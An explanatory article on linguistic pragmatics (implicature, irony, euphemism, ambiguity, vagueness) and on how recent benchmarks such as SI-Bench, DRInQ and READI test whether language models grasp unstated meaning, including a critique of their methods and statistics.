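# How language models read irony, euphemism, ambiguity and vagueness: the effect of unstated context

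## What is said and what is meant

People often mean something other than what their words mean. Someone who says the room is cold may want the window shut. Pragmatics is the study of language in use, and two of its basic concepts are literal and intended meaning. The literal meaning of an utterance is what its words mean without context. The intended meaning is what the speaker wants the listener to understand. Listeners use context to infer the intended meaning from the literal one, usually so quickly that they do not notice.

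Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. In conversation, they, like people, have to infer what a speaker means from what is said. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) tested eight models on real conversations, and the models' analyses scored lowest on euphemism, ambiguity, irony and vagueness.

Take a host who wants a guest to leave. It is one in the morning, and she might use any of these sentences:

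- "Please go home now."
- "You must be tired."
- "Do stay another five hours."
- "Shall I call you a taxi?"
- "We could finish fairly soon."

Only "Please go home now" states her wish. The guest has to infer it from the other four, because the literal meanings of their words don't state it.

### Grice's account of implicature

Most later work starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which separates what a speaker says, in a narrow sense tied to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates. An implicature is a meaning the speaker suggests without stating, which the listener works out from the words and the context. In Grice's opening example, A asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and B answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B doesn't say that the friend is dishonest, but may be implicating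 that he is the sort of person who might steal.

Even the narrow sense of "say" needs a little context. To know what someone has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a listener must know who "he" is, when the speaker is talking, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. Likewise, a guest who hears "Please go home now" must know whom the host is addressing. Speaking plainly therefore narrows the gap between words and meaning but does not close it.

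What makes a listener look for more than the literal meaning? Grice's answer is that conversation is normally a joint effort, in which each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the talk requires. He called this the Cooperative Principle and filled it in with four groups of maxims. Quantity asks for as much information as the exchange needs, and Quality for truth and adequate evidence. Relation asks for relevance, Manner for clarity, brevity and order. Speakers break these maxims constantly. A quiet breach, such as a lie, misleads people. But when a speaker breaks a maxim openly, or seems to, the listener has a puzzle: why would a cooperative person talk like that? The implicature is the solution. Here is Grice's pattern of reasoning, applied to "You must be tired":

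1. The host has said that the guest must be tired.
2. She gives no sign that she has stopped cooperating, so her remark ought to be informative and relevant.
3. Taken literally, it is hardly either. The guest knows better than she does whether he is tired, and nobody asked.
4. The remark does make sense if she thinks that the evening should end.
5. She knows that he can work this out, and she does nothing to stop him.
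6. So she wants him to understand that it is time to go.

In Grice's account, a listener may grasp an implicature at once, without running through such a list, as long as an argument of this kind could replace the intuition. The speaker can also cancel the implicature. If the host adds "but have another drink, I'm wide awake", step 5 fails and the guest can stay.

The weak point is step 4. The host might instead be offering the spare room or apologising for a dull evening, and either would also make her remark relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* makes this objection with the sentence "Some athletes smoke", which usually suggests that not all of them do. The standard derivation is that a cooperative speaker would have said "all" if "all" were true. But the speaker did not say "several" either, and hardly anyone concludes that "several" would be false. The same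 reasoning gives the right answer in only one of these cases. So it seems to be better at justifying an implicature that the listener already recognises than at finding one. Grice conceded part of this, allowing that where several explanations would fit, the implicature is an open list of alternatives.

The encyclopedia entry also questions whether speakers are as cooperative as Grice's theory requires. A defendant who answers a question about a bank robbery with "I took my mother to the hospital that day" implicates that he was elsewhere, even though he is trying to hide the truth. Even the host is only partly cooperative, since she puts good manners ahead of clarity. This is less of a problem for the guest than for the theory, because he only needs to assume that she had some reason for choosing those words.

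### Shared knowledge

Grice listed what a listener draws on: the words and what they refer to, the Cooperative Principle, the context of the utterance, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this available and know or assume that they do. The last item is shared knowledge, which speaker and listener both have and know the other has. Suppose the host has a flight at six, and the guest has heard about it from a friend without her knowing. He knows why she wants him to leave, but she doesn't know that he has heard about the flight, so she can't rely on it when she hints.

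Spelling this out leads to a regress: each knows about the flight, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on common ground (another name for shared knowledge), counts the propositions in the first four levels. There are $2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30$ for two people and 120 for three, and nobody checks that many during a conversation. The philosopher David Lewis gives a more plausible account, which replaces the regress with a public basis. For example, a clock in plain view of two people shows each of them that it is late and that the other can see the clock.

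The entry also distinguishes two kinds of common ground. Personal common ground comes from events people have experienced together, and communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as pediatricians or speakers of English. A guest who has seen this host use the same line on other people has personal common ground with her, while a stranger has to rely on what people generally mean by such remarks.

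### High-context and low-context communication

According to Oliver's *From Class to Culture* (2016), the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall defined a high-context message in his 1976 book *Beyond Culture* as one where most of the information is in the setting or the people, and very little is in the explicit words. In a low-context message, most of the information is in the words. *Understanding Cultural Differences*, by Hall and Hall, illustrates high-context communication with twins who grew up together and need few words. Its low-context examples include two lawyers in a courtroom, who need many words, and a mathematician programming a computer.

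"Please go home now" is low-context, while "Do stay another five hours", said by someone who wants the guest to leave, is extremely high-context. Hall and Hall add that changing the level of context also communicates something, and that becoming more explicit can signal displeasure. If a host hints for an hour and then says "Please go home now", the guest learns both what she wants and that she is annoyed.

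Hall also applied the terms to whole cultures, placing Japan and China towards the high-context end and Germany and the United States towards the low-context end. This use is much less well supported. Oliver objects that it treats nations as uniform, ignoring differences of class, region and ethnicity. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*, reviewed research that relied on such country rankings and found that most of it was based on inadequate evidence and that its findings often contradicted each other.

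The distinction holds up much better for single messages, because the same sentence can be meant literally in one context and indirectly in another. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a Korean test set that places identical sentences in different stories. In one, a wife getting ready to go out asks her husband about the weather, and he says that it's nice outside. In another, she sees him lying on the sofa all weekend and says the same thing to him. The husband is reporting the weather, while the wife is suggesting that he get up. Only cues distinguish the two meanings. A cue is any piece of text or situation that points to the intended meaning without stating it.

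### Irony, euphemism, ambiguity and vagueness

The host's four indirect sentences differ in what the guest has to infer. Huang and colleagues group irony and euphemism under implied meaning, where the speaker has a definite message but doesn't state it. They group ambiguity and vagueness under equivocation, where the speaker's intention is uncertain. People equivocate when any direct answer would have bad consequences for them.

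**Irony** is the use of words to convey roughly the opposite of their literal meaning, often as criticism. Grice's example is a man who says "X is a fine friend" after X has betrayed the man's secret to a business rival. The speaker doesn't believe it, his audience knows that, and he knows that they know, so they look for a related claim and settle on the contradictory one. An invitation such as "Do stay another five hours" cannot be false, but it can be insincere, and a guest can recognize this by similar reasoning. He needs to know that the host does not want him to stay that long, and that she expects him to know it. Without that knowledge, irony looks like sincerity. The Stanford entry describes a truck driver in a blizzard who tells his dispatcher in Denver, where it is sunny, "The weather's lovely." If she has no other information, she may well believe him and expect him on time.

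**Euphemism** is the use of mild or indirect words for a message that might hurt or embarrass. The literal meaning often gives no sign of that message. When a host tells a guest "You must be tired" as a way of asking him to leave, the remark may also be true, so the guest can't rely on an obvious falsehood to detect the request. He has to notice that the remark has little point as a comment on his health, and to know that people soften such requests to spare each other's feelings. The unstated message is definite in the sense that the host has one in mind, but "definite" should be read loosely, because Grice leaves the list of possible implied meanings open.

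**Ambiguity** leaves the listener with several possible interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity uses the term in the narrow linguistic sense, for a word or phrase with more than one meaning. "Shall I call you a taxi?" is ambiguous even in that sense, since the host could be offering to order the guest a taxi or to say that he is one. The guest is more concerned with her purpose, because she may be offering help or hinting that he should leave. Rain, or a remark of his about the last bus, would suggest an offer, while an hour of her yawning would suggest a hint. Sometimes nothing in the context settles the question, and it is sensible to ask. The host may prefer the ambiguity, because she can say she was only offering help if he takes offence. Grice noticed that a speaker who deliberately chooses an ambiguous expression sometimes conveys both meanings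 at once.

**Vagueness** is different, because there is no sharp meaning to find. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, treats the two as distinct kinds of uncertainty. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on vagueness relates them more closely, since a vague word also has many possible precise readings, but those readings lie side by side. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are neighbouring ways of making "tall" precise, whereas a baseball bat and the animal have nothing to do with each other. The entry models "tall" as "taller than $t$", where the threshold $t$ is open. If $t$ follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, then the probability that "tall" applies to a person of height $x$ is

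$$P(\text{tall} \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x-180}{5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm, with no height at which the word suddenly begins to apply.

"Fairly soon" works the same way. "We will finish by half past one" rules out every later time. "Fairly soon" strictly rules out none, but it makes earlier times more likely, so the guest learns something. If he knows the host's habits he can narrow the range, but no amount of context will give him an exact time. Her "could" is vague in another way, because it doesn't commit her to finishing at all. This is closer to the sense used by Huang and colleagues, who call an utterance vague when it has too little detail for the listener to tell where the speaker stands.

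### What a text-only model has to go on

A model that receives only text does not hear the host's voice or see her look at the clock. The Stanford entry notes that speakers tend to mark irony by intonation, while understatement and metaphor usually go unmarked, so losing the voice should matter most for irony. Text can make up for some of this loss. Readers catch plenty of irony in novels, and a transcript can include the hour or describe a yawn.

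The model also lacks a shared past with the people in the conversation, unless someone has written that past into the text. The Open Encyclopedia's entry on common ground makes a similar point about chatbots, which have no biography and so can build only limited personal common ground. Current models discuss leptons well, so the entry is less convincing when it suggests that nuclear physicists will wonder whether they can discuss them with a chatbot as they would with a colleague. A model trained on a large share of what people have written ought to be strong in communal knowledge, which includes a good deal about what hosts mean late at night. The model also has the conversation so far, but it may lack the particular fact that makes this host's sentence a hint.

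Using such a fact takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes the classic test for children. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, someone moves it to a cupboard, and the child has to predict where Jill will look. Younger children point to the cupboard, where the toy is, and older ones to the drawer, where Jill believes it to be. Of five such abilities that Wellman describes, preschoolers in North America and Europe found it hardest to understand that a person can feel one emotion and show another. A guest needs this understanding to see that a smiling host may be exhausted.

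A guest can misread a host in two ways. Under-reading is taking a remark at face value when the speaker meant more, as when the host hints that it is time to leave by saying "You must be tired", and the guest replies that he feels fine and pours another glass. Over-reading is finding an implied meaning that the context does not support, as when the host offers a taxi out of kindness because it is raining, and the guest takes it as a hint to go and leaves hurt. A listener who treats every remark as a hint will never under-read but will over-read most people, so a test made up only of hints cannot distinguish him from a good listener.

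Models can make both errors. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought, and Grice's six steps resemble one. Whether writing out such steps helps a model is an empirical question. The human case doesn't settle it, because people usually catch a hint without going through the steps.

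## SI-Bench: conversations that models read well and badly

SI-Bench tests how well language models understand private chats between two people and how well they reply in them. Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Hello Group took the chats from a social networking app where people mostly chat to build closer relationships. Models scored low on euphemism, ambiguity, irony and vagueness, but whether this means they can't read implied meaning depends a lot on how the researchers chose and scored the chats.

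### From chat to score

SI-Bench contains 2,221 Chinese dialogues, with plenty of dialect and slang. Each one stops at an awkward moment, just after the other person has sent a message that is hard to answer. The model has to reply on the user's behalf, and a clumsy reply might end the conversation.

Four annotators, working in pairs, selected the dialogues. One member of the pair labelled a dialogue with one of twelve situations and justified the choice. The other checked it, and they kept the dialogue only if they agreed completely. The researchers then removed identifying details and shortened overly long chats, leaving at least six turns in each.

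For the experiment they took 312 dialogues, spread evenly over the twelve situations, and gave them to eight models: Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 Max, and two versions of ByteDance's Doubao. The prompt told each model to act as an expert in social interaction who steers the conversation and builds a deep connection. Before writing a reply of at most 15 characters, the model had to fill in five fields:

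- motivation, the need behind the other person's message
- cause, what gave rise to that need
- emotional attitude, the feeling that the message implies
- social intention, what the user's reply should achieve
- communicative strategy, how the reply should achieve it

Motivation, cause and emotional attitude concern the other person, while social intention and communicative strategy concern how the user plans to reply. A model can therefore understand a message perfectly and still lose points on the last two.

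Three graduate students with backgrounds in psychology and linguistics gave each field 0, 5 or 10 points, and the researchers averaged their scores. Suppose a man suggests meeting on Saturday and the woman answers that work has been crazy lately. A model that attributes her message to her workload has probably misread her, and would get 0 for motivation. A model that notices she doesn't want to meet on Saturday is correct but superficial, and would get 5. To get 10, it would have to identify her unspoken motive, perhaps that she has lost interest and wants to let him down gently. Krippendorff's alpha for the annotators' agreement was 0.712, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is decent for judgements of this kind, but it leaves room for disagreement about what people meant.

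### The twelve situations

Huang, Zhao and Gao divide the twelve situations into two groups of six. In the first, the words leave the meaning uncertain, which the researchers connect with Hall's high-context communication. In the second, the two people are negotiating who has the upper hand, which the researchers say often takes a low-context form. The table shows the researchers' ranking of all twelve by the models' mean reasoning scores.

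| Situation | What the other person does | Group | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value test | asks the user to prove their social, economic or personal worth | low-context | top five |
| Authenticity test | doubts the user's looks, status or stories | low-context | top five |
| Commitment test | probes how sincere or exclusive the user is | low-context | top five |
| Counter test | turns a challenge back on the user | low-context | top five |
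| Rejection | refuses a request or invitation, openly or implicitly | low-context | 6th to 8th |
| Push-pull | suddenly cools after a warm period | low-context | 6th to 8th |
| Hint | gives part of the information and leaves the rest unsaid | high-context | top five, or 6th to 8th |
| Humour | uses wit or double meanings to make a point indirectly | high-context | top five, or 6th to 8th |
| Euphemism | softens a message that might hurt or embarrass | high-context | bottom four |
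| Irony or sarcasm | says the opposite of what they mean | high-context | bottom four |
| Ambiguity | says something with several conflicting readings | high-context | bottom four |
| Vagueness | says too little to show where they stand | high-context | bottom four |

The researchers name four of the five best-scored situations, the four tests, and the four worst. Most of the rest can be worked out by elimination. They say that only four of the top five were low-context, so the remaining one must be high-context. Four of the high-context situations are at the bottom, so it must be hint or humour.

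The ranking therefore doesn't split cleanly into explicit and implicit messages. Hints are implicit, and humour in SI-Bench's sense is indirect too, yet models handled one of them about as well as open challenges. Rejection and push-pull are in the middle, although they belong to the low-context group, a label that suits them badly. Someone who sends warm messages for a week and then barely answers conveys the change without stating it, which is about as high-context as communication gets under Hall's definition. If push-pull were moved to the other group, the ranking would follow explicitness somewhat more closely, but hint or humour would still be out of place.

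### How much 26 dialogues can show

SI-Bench has 312 dialogues, 26 for each of its twelve situations. The dialogues differ a lot in difficulty, so models may score badly on a situation just because it happens to include several hard ones. Testing eight models doesn't solve this, because they were all tested on the same 26 dialogues.

A rough calculation gives the size of the problem. If the scores of single dialogues within a situation have a standard deviation of $s$ points, then the difference between the average scores of two situations has a standard error of

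$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{26}+\frac{1}{26}} \approx 0.28\,s.$$

Huang and colleagues don't report $s$. An annotator who gave 0 to a fifth of the analyses, 5 to two fifths and 10 to two fifths would produce a spread of 3.7 points. Averaging over annotators and fields lowers this, so 2 or 3 is a reasonable guess for $s$. At $s = 2$, two situations have to differ by about 1.1 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by about 1.6 points for a test of this size to detect the difference four times out of five. At $s = 3$, the figures are 1.6 and 2.3 points.

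This is coarse for a ten-point scale, and there are 66 pairs of situations to compare. The order of situations ranked next to each other, such as vagueness and irony, is therefore only weak evidence of which one models find harder.

The difference between the two groups is better supported. With 156 dialogues in each group, a gap of about 0.4 to 0.7 points is enough to distinguish it from chance. If the labels were shuffled at random, the four lowest-ranked situations would all be high-context about 3% of the time, because only 15 of the 495 ways to pick four situations out of twelve consist entirely of high-context ones. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, since the researchers singled out the four worst situations after seeing the ranking. Still, the models probably did analyse the high-context dialogues less well as a group, though the reason is much less certain.

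### Is surface wording the explanation?

Huang and colleagues conclude that "current models mainly rely on surface semantics for reasoning", meaning that models do well when the words state the message and badly when they have to infer it from cues. This would produce the pattern they found, but it is their interpretation of a ranking. They did not compare more and less open versions of the same message, and they don't report how many of the low scores came from literal readings. An analysis gets 0 for motivation whether it finds an insult in a friendly remark or misses a real one, so we can't tell from low scores alone whether a model read too much into a remark or too little.

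The groups differ in how SI-Bench defines them as well as in explicitness. The four tests are defined by what the speaker wants. A commitment test, for example, is a message meant to find out how sincere or exclusive the user is. A model that recognises the type has already found the motivation, and a question such as "How many other people are you talking to on here?" is easy to recognise. Irony and euphemism are ways of saying something, and people use them for many purposes. A sarcastic "You must be so busy and important" might express hurt or flirtation, or it might be a disguised commitment test, so a model that detects the sarcasm still has to find the motive. A model that was good at inferring intentions might therefore show much the same ranking, because "motivation" is an easier field to fill in for the tests.

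Ambiguous and vague messages are also hard to score because they may have no right answer. The researchers say that the intent behind an equivocal message is uncertain, and that the model should ask for clarification instead of guessing. But the motivation field is for what the other person wants, and the scale reserves 10 points for the deep or unspoken motive. It is unclear how an annotator should score "she may not have decided yet", which could be the best available answer but names no hidden motive. The annotators may also have disagreed about the hidden motive, in which case even a good analysis would get a middling average. Agreement figures for each situation would help here, but Huang, Zhao and Gao report agreement only for the whole set.

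Missing context could also matter, because the researchers shortened the longest chats. They tried to keep the important context, but such cuts obscure a blunt question about income less than a message that depends on something said two days earlier.

The scores for each situation appear to cover the whole analysis, including the plan for the reply. An evasive message is hard to answer even when fully understood, so weak plans may explain part of the drop in scores on vagueness.

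These objections apply less to euphemism and irony than to ambiguity and vagueness. A speaker who uses euphemism or irony has a definite message in mind, and two annotators recognised the euphemism or irony from the transcript alone, so the text must have contained usable cues. Models plausibly score badly on these two categories because they rely on surface wording, although the difference in how SI-Bench defines its categories would still lower the scores. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the motive and the relationship fixed and change only how openly the speaker states the message.

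### The human baseline

"Worst" in SI-Bench means worst relative to the models' other scores. For comparison with people, the researchers asked one graduate student with a background in psychology to analyse and answer the same dialogues. The scores below are averages over all the situations, and the last column is the plain average of the eight models.

| Part | Human expert | Best model | Average of eight models |
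|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 5.68 | 8.04 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6.03 |
| Cause | 5.41 | 8.01 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6.11 |
| Emotional attitude | 6.99 | 9.06 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.69 |
| Social intention | 7.68 | 8.22 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.32 |
| Communicative strategy | 7.11 | 7.69 (Qwen 2.5 Max) | 6.93 |
| Reply without written analysis | 6.40 | 5.94 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5.09 |

The best models described the other person's motives, circumstances and feelings better than the expert did, by around two points or more. Even the average model was ahead on these three fields, although one of the Doubao models scored only 2.63 on motivation. The expert did better than the average model at planning a reply, and better than all of them at writing one. (The researchers also had models reply after writing out the analysis, and the annotators more often preferred the replies written without it.)

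Given these numbers, the finding about the four situations may not be specific to models. Models analysed euphemism less well than they analysed commitment tests, but the expert may have too. In their discussion of the ranking, Huang and colleagues compare models with each other but don't compare them with the expert on each situation. If the expert's scores fell just as far on the same four situations, these messages are probably hard for any reader, or hard to score.

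The human scores need caution as well. The expert wrote much less than the models, which the researchers attribute to people going with a first impression while models work through many possibilities. But their scale gives full marks for cause only when an analysis ties several pieces of context together, so short answers lose points even when the person understood everything. The comparison of replies is also uncertain. If single reply scores vary by about 3 points, a gap of 0.46 over 312 dialogues is borderline and could be due to chance. Most of the other models trailed by a point or more, which is harder to explain by chance.

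SI-Bench compares models with only one graduate student, and the researchers acknowledge that relying on a single expert may underestimate how well experts can do. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *SocialEval*, where models choose among prepared responses to scripted stories in Chinese and English. Their models did worse than people both in the interpersonal abilities the stories call for and in reaching the goals. This may be partly because the format doesn't reward long analysis.

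### Models and tests from 2026

All eight models in SI-Bench are from 2024 or 2025. Nobody seems to have tested newer models on its dialogues, but three benchmarks from 2026 cover related topics.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRiL*, come closest. They designed 560 seed situations by hand, had GPT-5.5 expand them into Chinese scenes, and kept 2,196 after native speakers had reviewed and revised them. One of their six categories, implicit intention, covers hints, silence, vague answers, indirect refusals and sarcasm, which is most of SI-Bench's high-context group. Twelve models, among them GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote an analysis of each scene. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked the analysis against a list of points for that scene. If $m$ is the number of expected points that the analyses made, $p$ the number of listed errors, such as motives asserted without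 evidence, and $n$ the number of points available, the score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0, \frac{m-p}{n}\right).$$

An unexpected interpretation can also score well if the scene supports it, which avoids part of SI-Bench's trouble with open intentions.

Analyses in the implicit intention category averaged 67.8 out of 100, and the averages for all six categories fell between 67.0 and 69.5. This doesn't refute Huang and colleagues, because the reviewers had removed scenes with obvious cues. All six categories require inference, so there is no explicit group to compare them with. The result mostly suggests that models analyze implied intentions about as well as unspoken conflicts or questions of power.

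One scene illustrates reading at face value. An account manager asks a colleague, Wang Lei, to introduce him to a client's technical director. Wang, who usually answers quickly, takes half a day to reply that the client has had many staff changes. When pressed, he sends a link to the official application page. Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models in the test, treated the staff changes as the real reason and missed the late reply. It scored 0. GPT-5.1 identified the delay, Wang's avoidance of the introduction by dealing only with the request for a contact, and the use of the staff changes as a polite buffer. It scored 92. Both models were given the same text, so in this case at least, reliance on surface wording was a weakness of one model and not of language models in general.

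The human comparison came out much as it had in SI-Bench. Four adults with bachelor's degrees worked through 110 of the scenes and averaged 48.5 on analysis, against 69.1 for the models. On replies, the people scored 44.2 and the models 31.1, although Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K2.5 (in its reasoning mode) did better than the people. As above, Lan and colleagues suggest that people may understand things they don't bother to write down, while the checklist counts only what they write. In the analysis, both the people and every model scored lowest on inferring what the characters knew, wanted and feared.

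There is some doubt about using a model as the judge. In *SocialArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two models' responses to the same social scene. On a sample of 152 of these comparisons, AI judges agreed with a panel of human experts about 44% of the time, while a single human annotator agreed with the panel 84% of the time. Checking a response against a list of points is easier than choosing a winner, and in a check by Lan and colleagues, their judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.80. But the judge's score for a given model was still off by 4.6 points on average, and the six categories differ by only 2.4 points from best to worst, so their order means very little.

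SocialArena also suggests that SI-Bench's results may not generalise to other settings. Wang and colleagues count SI-Bench among the tests that cover a single setting, dating apps. In their own data on 15 models and 5,702 scenes, the ranking of models changed with the kind of scene. The rankings for romantic scenes and conflicts had relatively little in common, so a model that reads flirtation well may be mediocre at reading a quarrel. Wang and colleagues agree with SI-Bench on the gap between analysis and reply. Six of the ten most common themes in their annotators' written criticism concerned what the model did in the scene, such as failing to calm a conflict.

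The most direct evidence on the newest models comes from *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 137 questions in Chinese to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and to 14 native speakers. Each question describes a scene and offers three responses to rank from best to worst. Only a fully correct order counts, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Two of the eleven abilities tested are close to SI-Bench's contrast. Social perception includes identifying the direct meaning of cues, and the models got 78.9% of these questions right, compared with 66.7% for the people. Social understanding means inferring needs, thoughts and feelings that nobody has expressed, and the models got 80.6% right, compared with 81.5% for the people. So the models did no worse at inferring what was unstated than at social perception.

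Each of these abilities has only 12 questions, so one question is worth 8 points. The format probably helps as well because, unlike in SI-Bench, the models only have to rank three responses and don't have to come up with the hidden meaning themselves.

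## Same words, more or fewer cues

The situations in SI-Bench differ in more than how openly people speak, so the score gaps between them are hard to explain. A fairer test keeps the words the same and changes only the context. Any change in a model's answer is then an effect of the context, and a model that gives the same answer when the meaning has changed has failed to use the context.

This design also limits how well a model can score from surface wording alone. If a sentence appears in two stories and means something different in each, a model that looks only at the sentence gives the same answer both times and is right at most once, so it can't score above 50%. With $k$ stories and a different meaning in each, the limit is $1/k$.

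### One sentence in two stories

Koo and colleagues' Korean test uses each of 120 sentences twice, once as a plain statement and once as an indirect request, promise or expression of feeling. In one story, a girl asks what is for dinner tomorrow, and her mother answers that it is beef. In the other, the girl has just said that she would like beef, so the same answer is a promise. Readers chose among four descriptions of what the speaker was doing: the right one, the one that fits the other story, and two random ones.

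Twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier, and 52 young South Korean adults took the test. The table shows the percentage of right answers for three of the models and for the adults.

| Reader | Plain statement | Indirect meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.7 | 58.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 87.5 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| People | 75.2 | 80.1 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus have almost the same overall score, 71.4% and 71.9%, but Claude 3 Opus was the only model that did better on indirect meanings than on plain statements. The other eleven, including GPT-4, did worse on indirect meanings, by 32 points on average, and seven of them beat the human participants on plain statements. A bias towards answering "plain statement" would produce this pattern, because that answer is right in one story and wrong in the other. A test with only indirect sentences would have shown that these models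 were poor at understanding hints, but not that a habit of literal reading was part of the reason.

The models are old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The researchers also decided the right answers themselves, a weakness that testing newer models would not fix. In one item, a member of staff tells people queuing outside a restaurant that it's sold out. The official answer is that she is suggesting they eat elsewhere, but all 52 people and all twelve models took her to be giving information. The story probably has too few cues for a hint, and the queue apparently isn't enough. In another item, a speaker says that it's too cold and gives a clearer cue by pointing at the air conditioner, and 51 of the 52 people and ten of the twelve models recognised a request.

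### Questions with five possible meanings

Each item in *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) has a question, a scene and five possible meanings, and annotators decided which meaning was right. In one item, a timid guest asks a host who is sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The right answer is that the guest wants the window closed. The other options include telling the host to put on a jacket and offering to turn on the heater. The same question could mean either of these in another scene.

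Arai and Ren picked 30 everyday questions by hand and had GPT-4o extend them to 300. GPT-4o then wrote scenes in which each question would serve a particular purpose, such as scolding, offering or apologising. Five annotators read each scene, and the researchers kept only the 819 items for which at least four annotators chose the same meaning. For their benchmark they took 400 hard items, where models agreed less with the annotators or where the annotators' choice differed from the meaning GPT-4o wrote the scene to convey.

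On these 400 items OpenAI's o3 did best, with an accuracy of 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.65, GPT-5 got 0.62 and GPT-5 Nano got 0.45, while people averaged 0.88. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its introduction gives 76% for GPT-4o as the best model, which the table puts at 62%.)

The 21-point gap between o3 and people is real, but the choice of items makes it larger than it would be on ordinary questions. The researchers kept only items on which people agreed, then favoured those on which models disagreed with them. If the human score is the share of annotators who chose the majority answer, it can't fall below 0.8, because at least four out of five annotators agreed on every item. GPT-4o reached 82% on the whole annotated set, though it had an advantage because it had written the scenes.

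Arai and Ren describe two typical errors that models make. The first is attributing ill will. An older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model interpreted it as meaning that the younger one obviously couldn't cope. The second is fixing on one detail. A parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music now asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn down the volume, but the model interpreted it as an apology for not respecting the child's love of music.

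In both errors, the models read too much into the context, which would be unexpected if they relied on surface wording. They gave "confidently" and "sheepish" more weight than people did. A confident tone is compatible with contempt, but most listeners would want better evidence before concluding that someone offering to carry the shopping was being nasty.

DRInQ shows that models over-read, but not whether they do so more often than they under-read. Arai and Ren give examples of both errors without counting them, and the answer options make over-reading easy. Each item offers the question's default meaning, usually the literal one, and four meanings that fit particular scenes. When one of those four is right, a model that picks a wrong option at random will choose another implied meaning three times out of four.

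### Taking cues away

In both of these tests, the context changes what the speaker means. A test of how performance depends on the amount left unstated has to keep the meaning the same while varying the strength of the cues.

*HearInContext* (Gao, Tian and Suo, 2026) tests speech recognition with pairs of words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower". A synthetic voice asks an assistant to add one of them to a shopping list, and the recording is identical whichever word is correct. Only the earlier conversation shows which word is correct. It might be about baking or about choosing a rose as a gift, without mentioning either word. In other versions, the earlier conversation names the word, is about something unrelated, or is left out.

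A speech recogniser that ignores the conversation must write the same word for every sound-alike in a set, so it can get at most 49.6% of the English cases right (550 sets, 1,108 cases). Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B got 44.0% right without any context, 73.7% with cues in the conversation, and 90.8% when the conversation named the word. With an unrelated conversation, it got 41.4%. In Mandarin, it got 45.4% without context, 71.8% with cues, and 83.2% when the conversation named the word.

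In English, cues alone gave this model 63% of the gain that naming the word gave, and in Mandarin 70%. For the three other recognisers that can use context, the share was between about 50% and 65%. Choosing between two words is much simpler than understanding a hint, but the results show that models pick up a good deal from unstated context and that stating the point still helps a lot.

Two further studies change the wording and leave the rest of the situation as it is, or try to. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, tested indirect requests in English and Korean with a benchmark called READI. Each item has a picture of a social situation, something that a person in it says, and four possible intentions. The requests come in three levels, which the researchers illustrate with an open window:

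1. "Can you open the window?" is indirect only in form, because people use such questions as requests all the time.
2. "I wish we had some fresh air" is no request, but it mentions what the speaker wants.
3. "The air feels stuffy" mentions neither the window nor the wish.

Eight models averaged 80%, 85% and 45% on the three levels in English, and 77%, 58% and 50% in Korean. Accuracy fell overall as the wording got weaker, but most of the fall came in a single step. The strongest general models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, showed smaller drops, averaging 93%, 100% and 70% in English and 100%, 86% and 75% in Korean.

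READI has 45 English and 57 Korean items, or about 15 to 19 per level, and the items at different levels show different scenes, so a few difficult pictures at the third level could account for part of the drop. In Korean, the correlation between level and accuracy was not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues also shuffled the pictures, so that each remark came with an unrelated scene. Accuracy fell for most models, which the researchers take as evidence that the test requires the picture. But Gemini 3 fell only from 93% to 80% in English, and GPT-5.2 from 82% to 73%, where guessing would give 25%. The remark and the answer options must therefore be enough to identify most of the intentions. The models' most common failure at the harder levels was under-reading, in which they treated a request as a description of the situation. But every remark in READI is a request, so a model that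 interpreted everything as a request would do very well.

The other study, *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), uses 653 real questions with photos, collected from Korean websites. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to state what the user had left out, and people checked the rewrites. One user had asked whether there were more baby dragons besides the three in the picture, and the rewritten question named the game and the quest. With the rewritten questions, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.5% to 56.7%, and GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%.

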